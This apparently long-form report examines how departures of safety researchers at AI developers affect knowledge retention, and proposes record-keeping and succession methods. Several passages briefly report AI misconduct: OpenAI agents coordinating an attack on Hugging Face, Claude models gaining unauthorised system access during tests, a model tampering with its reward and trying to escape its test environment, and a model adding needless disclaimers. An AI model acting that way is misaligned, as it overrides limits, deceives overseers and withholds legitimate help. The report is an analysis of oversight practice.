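Studies of shipyards and laboratories can only suggest what happens when an AI developer loses safety staff. Departures from the developers themselves provide less evidence, but it is more direct. Since 2024 OpenAI has closed or reorganized several safety teams and replaced most of their leaders, and safety researchers have also left Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most news reports focus on whether these people left in protest. That matters less for key-person dependence than what they knew, who took over their work, and whether anything later went wrong because nobody still at the company knew enough.

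### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Both its leaders resigned within days of each other in May 2024, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Another team advised on how ready the company was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That team closed when its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

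OpenAI's Preparedness team tests whether a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Its first two heads each held the post for less than a year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The third, Dylan Scandinaro, held it for about five months. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this, and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) describes Scandinaro's move as the only change.

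OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, a group of seven, promoted the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed the team's closure, and OpenAI gave CNN (2026) no immediate comment. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026, according to Gizmodo. In the same week, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, was also leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists that work as model alignment, rule-based reward systems, and the Preparedness tests.

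| Date | Change | Explanation given | Who took over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign; Superalignment closes | Leike: safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Wider research teams | Goldman and Kahn |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry stops leading Preparedness | New job in research on AI reasoning | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Obsolete |
| October 2024 | Brundage resigns; AGI Readiness closes | Brundage wanted independence and freedom to publish | Several teams, including Mission Alignment | Obsolete |
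| March 2025 | Candela stops leading Preparedness | Candela wanted to do hands-on work again | Several teams, under a Safety Advisory Group | Obsolete |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closes | None at first | Its staff move to other teams | Platformer |
| July 2026 | Heidecke leaves; safety merges with research | Faster training and releases had made safety work harder to coordinate | Saachi Jain as interim head, under Mia Glaese | Stan, Gizmodo |
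| July 2026 | Scandinaro stops leading Preparedness | OpenAI: the team still exists | Separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all under Jain | Engadget |

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join the evaluator METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*, 2026). The researchers gave these explanations themselves, and neither company appears to have announced who took over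 their work.

### What the successors inherited

All three heads of Preparedness stayed at OpenAI when they gave up the post, so their successors could still ask them questions. A team loses much less knowledge when an expert moves to another job in the company than when the expert resigns, although the expert gradually gets out of practice. Because their tenures were so short, the heads may also have known less of the team's history than their staff did.

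When Heidecke left, OpenAI promoted Jain, who had already led safety teams there. Heidecke had also been promoted from within, having joined in 2021, about three years before succeeding Lilian Weng as head of safety systems. The company therefore seems to have had backups for its safety managers. News reports rarely mention more junior staff, so if the only engineer who understands a particular reward function resigns, the public will probably never hear about it.

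Brundage's departure is the clearest public example of a planned handover. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that some of the AGI Readiness team's projects would move to Mission Alignment and that he was working with Achiam on the transfer. But Mission Alignment closed about 16 months later, and Achiam resigned about five months after that. Anyone who continues those projects now depends on a second handover, and OpenAI has published little about it.

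In 2025 OpenAI also tried to build continuity into its Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that decides which safeguards a model needs. It planned to change the group's chair every year, which a spokesperson said would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh views. A former chair who stays at the company can serve as a second expert. The first chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years but left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

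Dividing Preparedness by subject changes who knows what, even if nobody leaves. The case for the split, as given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), is that a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers can influence what they build. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risk assessments. A cybersecurity lead and a biology lead could each judge a model safe without noticing that both had relied on the same flawed test. Jain is now the obvious person to notice such a problem, so Jain's post is more important than it was.

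### Why losing a group is worse than losing one person

Successors can learn from colleagues only if those colleagues stay. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported the largest known loss of safety staff at a single company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by August. He said some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but the article names ten people who had left. In response, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

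Suppose that two of the 30 people understood each subject. If one of them leaves, the other can do the work and train a replacement. If 14 people leave at random before anyone can train replacements, the company loses both experts in about 21% of its subjects. But colleagues who work closely together often leave for the same reasons. If the two experts in each subject leave as a pair, the company loses 47% of its subjects, the same share it would have lost with only one expert in each.

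The departures in 2024 were probably connected. If each of 30 people had an independent 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a loss of 14 or more would happen about once in 1,100 years. Either the normal rate was much higher, or something had made many people want to leave at once. Kokotajlo did not think the people who left had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up". A shared grievance can lead much of a team to leave without any coordination. This makes succession planning harder, because a serious dispute over safety could drive out both an expert and their deputy.

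The German study of inventors' deaths is also less reassuring for a developer that loses most of a team. Firms in that study may have kept up the survivors' output by promoting them, but such a developer has few people left to promote. A mass dismissal has the same effect as a mass resignation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers this autumn, which Forlini covered, was a small example.

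Gradual departures also add up, but they give people time to teach each other. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Of 29 authors who worked at OpenAI when the papers appeared, only five were still there in October 2024, roughly what would remain after five years if about 30% left each year. The sample is small and may include some people twice, and several of those who left did so to found Anthropic. Much of what these people knew about the models of 2019 is now out of date, but their reasons for the company's early safety practices could still be useful.

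### Safety documents before and after

If the only person who knows how to run a test leaves, we would expect the test to disappear from the company's later documents. OpenAI's 2025 documents seem to contain an example. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy for measuring catastrophic risks, OpenAI promised to test models after giving them extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering, which helps show what a determined misuser could get out of a model. The second version, published in April 2025, a few weeks after Candela stepped down, no longer included that promise. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

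Lost knowledge is a poor explanation for either change. According to OpenAI, Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. Staff also still knew how to run the test. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI gave a copy extra training in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become. Critics may reasonably object to the company's decision to require the test less often, but training a deputy would not have prevented it.

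Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly pointed out the dropped promise. He knew what to look for and could compare two public documents. Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so divided between groups that "I could never really tell what we had promised". That employee did not know whom to ask even while working at the company, which suggests that staff did not always know which colleagues knew what.

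David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. Readers could compare OpenAI's next reports with the earlier ones to see whether they omit tests without explanation or stop discussing the weaknesses of the tests that remain. The comparison would not reveal whether a test had been badly interpreted.

### Lapses that followed departures

No public investigation appears to have traced a safety failure at an AI developer to the departure of someone who would have prevented it. The most obvious candidate for such a link is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). To blame a departure, an investigator would have to show that someone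 who had left would have understood those signals, or that nobody took over the job of watching for them after someone left.

The timing does little to show whether the departures played a part. According to The Next Web, the agents had been coordinating for months, so much of their activity came before OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July. The 2024 departures came early enough to have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did. Axios, citing Wired, also reports that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the attacks came to light. A reorganisation can make people miss a warning even if all the experts stay, because they may be unsure whose job it is to respond.

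Sharma left Anthropic the same month the company published a risk report that overlooked its contractor chat platforms. Nothing in the later correction suggests that the departure and the oversight were connected.

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI changed or lost safety leaders so often that about 20 of the 27 months either included such a change or fell within three months after one. Most safety lapses in that period would therefore have come soon after a departure, even if only by coincidence.

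There is also a little evidence that the work continued. In early August 2026, just after Scandinaro's move, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company called critical. Somebody must still have been able to run the tests and persuade managers to act on them. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. A few weeks is also far too short to judge a reorganisation, and the staff who ran those tests had probably learned to do so under the old arrangement.

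### What people take with them

Departures can also benefit the company or the field. An anonymous source told Axios that the wider wave of exits from OpenAI's leadership in 2026 was a long-overdue removal of underperforming managers, but that comment covered commercial executives as well as safety staff. A stronger argument is that safety researchers continue their work elsewhere, so the field keeps their knowledge even though the company loses it.

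Leike is the best example. Within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, he joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", as he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). He planned to work on, among other things, weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The Superalignment team had published a paper on this problem in December 2023, and at least five of its 12 authors had left OpenAI by the following August. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents outperformed two human researchers on the same problem. The research continued after OpenAI closed the team that had started it, partly because the team had published its methods.

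People also move between developers. Anthropic has continued to recruit alignment researchers from OpenAI, and *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) mentions the departure of Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI. Scandinaro had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. John Schulman, who had led alignment at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left for a start-up in February 2025. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Weng, who left OpenAI in November 2024, was about to return in the summer of 2026. Weng would work on AI that helps to improve AI, and the models had changed greatly in the meantime, so the return would not give OpenAI an up-to-date safety expert.

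Leaving can also let people speak more freely. Brundage left partly because OpenAI's limits on publication had "become too much". *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Coxon's resignation drew wide attention to the risk of human extinction from AI. But an outside evaluator cannot learn from a general warning about AI how a particular model was trained, and people who know such details are usually obliged to keep them secret. Until May 2024, to keep their vested shares, departing OpenAI staff also had to sign lifelong agreements not to disclose information or criticise the company.

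*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) shows how much a departing employee cannot pass on. Benton complains that "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies" and calls on them to disclose more about their progress, incidents and near misses. There would be less need to ask for this information if former employees could take it with them. Benton can bring METR an understanding of how a developer works from the inside, which should help METR ask for the right records. METR would still do well to have someone else assess any work Benton did at Anthropic, since people reviewing their own work tend to miss the same mistakes again.

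General skills, such as designing a deception test or sensing when a good score is misleading, are useful to almost any developer or evaluator, but facts about one model's training are useful mainly to the company that trained it. If a researcher who remembers why Mythos Preview added needless disclaimers moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, that memory is confidential and of little use there, because nobody at OpenAI has to decide whether the next Claude model is safe to release. When a researcher leaves with such facts, the company loses them and the field gains almost nothing, unless the researcher joins an evaluator and the former employer allows their use there.

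## What AI labs record, and how they could plan for the loss of key staff

After a researcher leaves, colleagues have only the company's records and their own memories. Some engineers think the records are already good enough, because version control keeps every change to the code and training systems log settings, scores and restarts. They say someone with the right general training who has never worked on the model should be able to reconstruct whatever matters from these records. Sceptics answer that logs show what happened much better than they show why, and that nobody has yet shown that a newcomer can use them to reach a sound judgement about safety.

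Outsiders can determine only part of what AI labs record. They can read what developers publish and compare it with the few training histories released in full, but a company's internal records may be much better than its public ones.

### System cards and training logs

A system card mostly describes the finished model and the company's reasons for releasing it. An outside reader can understand the company's conclusion but usually can't check it. The card seldom includes versions of a test that staff tried and abandoned, warnings they decided to ignore, or the order in which they fixed problems. Developers also finish it shortly before launch, when staff have forgotten some details and have little time to look them up.

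Meta published a more complete history in 2022, when it released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers kept during two months of training. The logbook is more than 100 pages long, and much of it is about hardware failures. In its paper on the model, Meta reported at least 35 manual restarts after such failures. At times the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, rose sharply. The engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They also reported attempts that failed. At one point they switched to a simpler training algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled.

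A record of those failures is useful to a successor, who might otherwise repeat them, as somebody probably would without it. But the logbook contains little about safety. Meta did not use reinforcement learning on OPT-175B, so there was no reward code to explain. The entries are also written for people who already know Meta's software. A modern equivalent would have to cover post-training and evaluation, where Anthropic made most of the errors it has disclosed.

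Some open projects now publish more than Meta did. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code, logs and saved copies of the model from successive stages. Outsiders who suspect that one stage of training changed the model's behaviour can test the copies from before and after it. Marin, a project led from Stanford University, also records the reasons for its decisions. Its researchers open a public page for each experiment before running it, explain what they want to find out, and add the results later. For a model with 32 billion parameters, they describe how repeated spikes in the loss led them to change its design partway through training.

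These projects show that detailed records are practical for teams with few trade secrets. However, their models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and an outsider would have far fewer safety judgements to reconstruct.

### What companies disclose about training

Commercial developers have mostly become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

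Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models after release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which an outsider would want to know before trusting a test score. Meta, which had published the OPT-175B logbook, lost half its index score in a year. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025.

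Some of the fall reflects a change of method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions in 2025. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

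The index measures what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent notes internally. One question covers how a company organises the employees who build and release its model, but none covers how many of them understand any given part of it. The researchers also used AI agents to search for companies' disclosures. The agents found useful material, but people still reviewed every item, which is weak evidence that AI could not assemble a company's records unaided.

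### What the law requires

Laws now require developers to keep some records, even if they don't publish them. The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the training process, the data, the test results, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the act, developers keep these documents for ten years after a model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused to.

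California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company may black out trade secrets in these documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped a successor more than any other law discussed here, because it required developers to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The governor signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that rewrote most of it to resemble California's law.

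A company could probably satisfy all three laws with records that would leave important gaps for someone new to the work. A summary of the main design choices could be accurate without mentioning three days of discarded training or a monitor's tendency to misclassify one kind of cheating as inefficiency. The public also can't judge how useful the documents are. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

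None of these laws requires more than one person to understand the records. The Code of Practice comes closest. Under it, companies should give the people responsible for the most serious risks enough staff and access to information, and should use qualified evaluators. But a company with one excellent evaluator and several assistants could reasonably claim to comply.

Regulators in other industries ask for more. American nuclear reactors must have a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects larger firms to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager all the information the job needs, and its guidance suggests that the predecessor help by writing down unresolved problems. A similar handover rule would suit AI developers well, because it would add little paperwork and would apply just when the company was about to lose the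 departing person's knowledge.

### How nuclear operators decide whose knowledge to save first

A developer planning for departures could use a simple method from the nuclear industry to decide where to start. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company in the United States, introduced it in 2002 because many of its staff were close to retirement. According to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006), by the late 1990s the average employee was almost 47 and the average retirement age was 55. About 35% of the workforce then retired within six years.

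*Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) addressed the problem for the whole industry. Boyles had by then spent 26 years at TVA. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, South Africa's state power company, includes a risk matrix with the same two factors that TVA used.

The fullest guide is *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body. It tells managers to give each employee two scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them. One score depends on how soon the employee will probably leave, and the other on how critical their knowledge is and how hard it would be to replace.

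| Score | When the employee will probably leave | What the employee knows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented; no replacement is ready, and training one takes 3–5 years |
| 4 | In the third year | Critical, but some documents exist or people at other sites know part of it; 2–4 years |
| 3 | In the fourth year | Important, but documents exist or colleagues know it; 1–2 years |
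| 2 | In the fifth year | Covered by clear, current procedures; less than a year |
| 1 | In the sixth year or later | Common; the company can easily hire someone who knows it |

A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, with a dated plan for replacing the person and retaining what they know. For a total of 16 to 19, managers plan how to recruit a replacement who can train beside the expert. For 10 to 15, they think ahead about how to fill the job. Below 10, they only need to identify what the job involves and decide whether they will need a replacement.

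For the most urgent cases, the plan lists the critical knowledge, who has it, who is responsible for each action and the deadline for each. It often includes an interview by someone trained to draw out what experts do without thinking. Managers also consider how long the knowledge will stay relevant, and whether the expert wants to teach and the successor wants to learn.

In its guide, the IAEA warns that managers tend to score their best performers too highly. Someone can excel at a job that several colleagues could also do, so the IAEA asks the whole management team to review each score.

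The guide also includes a method for finding gaps in a team, in which managers list the skills the unit needs and mark who has each one. In its example, a simulator unit needed three instrumentation specialists and had none. One retirement and two transfers would also leave it a person short in reactor, turbine and licensing work.

### Scoring two jobs at an AI developer

Two invented employees show where the method would go wrong at an AI developer. Elena, who is 31, adjusts the monitors that check for cheating during reinforcement learning. Only she knows why each alarm's threshold is set where it is, and she has said nothing about leaving. Farid coordinates the writing of system cards, using an up-to-date checklist that a new employee could learn in a few months. He has handed in his notice.

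On the IAEA's scales, Elena scores 5 for knowledge and 1 for departure, which multiply to 5. Farid scores 2 for knowledge and 5 for departure, which multiply to 10. The company would therefore give more attention to Farid's job, even though it can fill that job without much trouble.

The method was built around retirement. TVA lost 35% of its staff in six years, or about 7% a year, and could predict most of those departures. An AI researcher, however, may resign at any age with a few weeks' notice, or be dismissed and lose access to the building the same day. A developer should instead score the chance that somebody will leave within a year. If a chance of 15% to 25% scores 4, and Elena has a 20% chance of leaving, her total rises to 20, which puts her in the most urgent group, while Farid's stays at 10.

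The IAEA recommends a retention plan for anyone who scores 5 for knowledge, whatever their expected leaving date, because they may be promoted, transfer or resign. This exception might work better for an AI developer than the main rule, so a safety team could ignore the departure score and make a plan for everyone who scores 5 for knowledge.

The training times also need to change. Few jobs on an AI safety team are old enough to require five years' experience, so almost nobody would qualify for the top score if managers read it literally. It would be more useful to compare training time with the time between releases. If Elena's replacement needs eight months of training and the company releases a model every four months, it will release about two models before the replacement is ready.

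There is also little evidence of how well the method works. The IAEA says the method has proved useful at many plants, but the measures suggested in its guide mostly count activity, such as the number of interviews or visits to a knowledge database. The guide suggests that a programme might count as a success if staff complete more than 80% of the plans. Workers at the Y-12 weapons plant could have completed every interview without mentioning the impurity in Fogbank. The method is an easy way to decide whom to talk to first, but a developer would need a separate check on whether those conversations helped.

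### Named successors and overlap

Most research on succession is about chief executives, because companies announce who they are and when they leave. Yan Zhang and Nandini Rajagopalan found in 2004 that American manufacturers performed better after a change of chief executive if the new one had been the heir apparent. They suggested that an heir learns the job in stages while the predecessor is still there to help. Having an heir probably explains only part of the difference, because companies that groom one may be better run, and a company in trouble may have to look outside.

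Naming one successor can also drive away the other candidates. When General Electric chose Jeffrey Immelt as its next chief executive in 2000, the two other finalists, Robert Nardelli and James McNerney, soon left to run Home Depot and 3M. A large company can survive such departures, but a safety team with three people who could do the leader's job might lose two of them by publicly choosing the third. The team could reduce this risk by naming deputies for particular tasks, so that several people can each expect to take over part of the leader's job.

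The best evidence on handovers comes from hospitals, where doctors pass patients to colleagues at the end of every shift. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported the results of a new handover routine at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, and the handovers took about as long as before.

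The researchers compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. The doctors were also handing over patients for a night and could usually ask questions the next day. But a safety team could easily adopt two parts of the routine. The expert should describe the current situation and warn of what might go wrong. The successor should then explain the work back, because this reveals misunderstandings while the expert can still correct them.

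Research is less helpful on how long an expert and successor should overlap. For safety work, it would make sense to measure the overlap in assessments instead of months. A successor who has shadowed the assessment of one release, led a second with the expert watching, and handled a third alone has seen more of the work than someone who shared an office with the expert for half a year between launches.

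### What a second expert is worth

If each employee has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of staying for two years is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If only one person has a piece of knowledge, the company has a 36% chance of losing it within two years. If two people have it and their decisions to leave are independent, the chance of losing both people in that time is 0.36 × 0.36, about 13%.

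The departures from OpenAI suggest that colleagues do not always leave independently. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the whole team leaves within the two years, perhaps after a dispute or a better offer from a rival. The chance of losing both experts is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13, or about 22%.

| People who have the knowledge | Chance of losing it in two years if they leave independently | The same, with a 10% chance that the whole team leaves |
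|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 42% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% |

A second expert helps a great deal in either case. A third and fourth add much less when the whole team might leave, because the risk stays at or above 10% however many people the team trains. To get it below 10%, the company needs good records or an expert in another part of the organisation. If the second expert works in a different team, with a separate 10% chance of leaving together, the risk of losing both experts falls from 22% to 18%.

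These figures assume that nobody replaces an expert who leaves. If the remaining expert always trains a new colleague before the next year begins, the company loses the knowledge only when both experts leave in the same year. If departures are independent, this reduces the two-year risk from 13% to 8%. The months after a first departure are therefore the most important time to train a replacement, but they are also when the remaining expert is busiest.

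The same numbers can be used to decide when a second expert is worth training. Suppose that teaching one and keeping them up to date takes 200 hours over two years. With the risk of a team departure included, this cuts the chance of losing the knowledge from 42% to 22%, or by about 21 percentage points before rounding. The company breaks even if the loss would set it back about 960 hours, or roughly six months of one person's work. A second expert is almost certainly worthwhile for understanding the main monitor, though not for many facts about a model. The case is stronger than the calculation suggests, because it leaves out that a second expert may also catch the first one's mistakes.

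### What developers do now

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about changes to its internal processes. With its April freeze, for example, it introduced a common specification for rewards and environments. Engineers who follow it no longer need a colleague to tell them which text a reward may read.

Anthropic also redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could go back. The company wanted to strengthen its defences quickly, but the moves probably spread knowledge too. A researcher who has built reward functions and then spends weeks on safeguards can tell colleagues things that nobody has written down. The IAEA lists such rotations among its methods for passing on knowledge.

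After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic wrote instructions for outside testers based on what it had learned. One instruction is that prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that it has no access. In the incidents, models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. A new employee at a testing company can follow this rule and, because Anthropic explained the reason for it, can also work out what to do in cases it doesn't cover.

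Researchers at the company also made use of past failures by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. The researchers could run this experiment only because the faulty environments still existed. A developer that deletes such environments after fixing them will have to rely on what staff remember about how serious the flaws were.

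Anthropic's account does not mention successors or second experts, but the company's plans for the loss of its founders are far more precise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that after Anthropic sells shares to the public, a company owned by seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use it, the share will vote in the same proportions as the public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

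The rule specifies which founders it covers. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that a footnote excludes Mann, although he has been at Anthropic since it began and the company still calls him a co-founder. The filing also lets the seven name successors confidentially, in order of preference.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, once the special share is gone the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so only about a third of its members would face election in any year. Companies have often used this arrangement to resist takeovers, but it also guarantees some continuity. A safety team that rotates its leaders could stagger their terms to get the same continuity.

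The founders' control has what software researchers call a truck factor of five, because it survives the loss of any four of them. At the 20% yearly turnover assumed above, and if departures are independent, it would have about a 6% chance of lapsing within two years. That is less than half the risk of losing a piece of safety knowledge held by two experts. Founders also usually stay much longer than other staff.

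However, the plan passes on voting power but not understanding. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board and will have the most influence once enough founders have gone. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They would depend on staff to tell them whether a model was safe.

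No developer appears to have published an equivalent rule for technical knowledge. The closest is OpenAI's plan to change the chair of its Safety Advisory Group every year, which covers only one post. A developer could easily adapt Anthropic's rule. For example, it might promise not to release another model that relies on its main monitor if, for 90 days, fewer than two people can explain how that monitor works. The company would need to define "explain", but the rule would give it a reason to train the second person before the first one left.

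### Cheap tests of the records

A developer could test whether its own records are good enough by taking one conclusion from a recent release, such as the claim that a monitor catches most attempts to hide a side task, and asking a newcomer to reach it independently. The newcomer would have a week to study the records from the time, but could not read the original conclusion or talk to the people who did the work. They would write down what they believed, how confident they were, and every question they had wanted to ask a colleague.

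The newcomer's questions may be more useful than the answer, because each shows a gap in the records that the original team can fill in a few sentences while its members still remember. If the newcomer reaches a different conclusion, either the records are incomplete or the original team made a mistake, and the company should want to know which. The exercise would take about a week of the newcomer's time and half a day of an expert's.

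One success would be weak evidence. Even if five newcomers in a row passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would still pass about 5% of the time. A developer should repeat the test with every release and include conclusions that turned out to be wrong, or newcomers will learn to guess that the monitor works.

Banks use another test that a developer could copy. American regulators encourage them to make employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave each year, so that somebody else has to do the work and may uncover a fraud. A safety team could send its main evaluator on leave during a minor release, ask colleagues not to call, and count the decisions that had to wait. The company could bring the evaluator back if something serious happened. It would learn more about its dependence this way than by asking people whether they have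 a backup.

### What better records would cost

The most obvious drawback of keeping records is the staff time, though it need not take much. Somebody who spent half an hour a day writing down the decisions in a two-month training run would spend 30 hours in total. The people who know the reasons for those decisions are usually the busiest, so a manager could assign a junior colleague to interview them and write the entries, which would also help the colleague learn the work.

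An outdated document can be worse than none, because a newcomer may trust a confident description of a system that has since changed. If each page has a 10% chance of becoming wrong every month, only about 53% of pages are still right after six months, and 28% after a year. Staff can limit the damage by putting the model's name and a date on each page, and by writing a test that fails when the code stops behaving as the page describes. Accounts of what happened in a particular run don't go out of date, so staff can leave them alone, and they deserve priority over descriptions of how the system works today.

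Good records also increase the harm from a leak, since a document that lets a competent stranger understand a model would be equally useful to a thief. To limit this harm, a developer can keep a log of errors, doubts and decisions that all technical staff may read, and put settings and methods in a restricted file that the log refers to. This split will sometimes be awkward, for the same reasons it was hard at Oak Ridge.

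Lawyers may also object, because a note recording a researcher's doubts about a test could appear in court after an accident. Employees therefore have a reason to write less than they know or to make every decision sound unanimous, which would leave out the doubts and disagreements a successor most needs to know about. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem in the United States, where pilots can usually avoid a penalty if they report an unintentional error to a confidential system run by NASA. A developer cannot give its staff immunity from a court, but it can promise not to punish them for honest log entries, and it can judge managers partly by whether the log contains any doubts.
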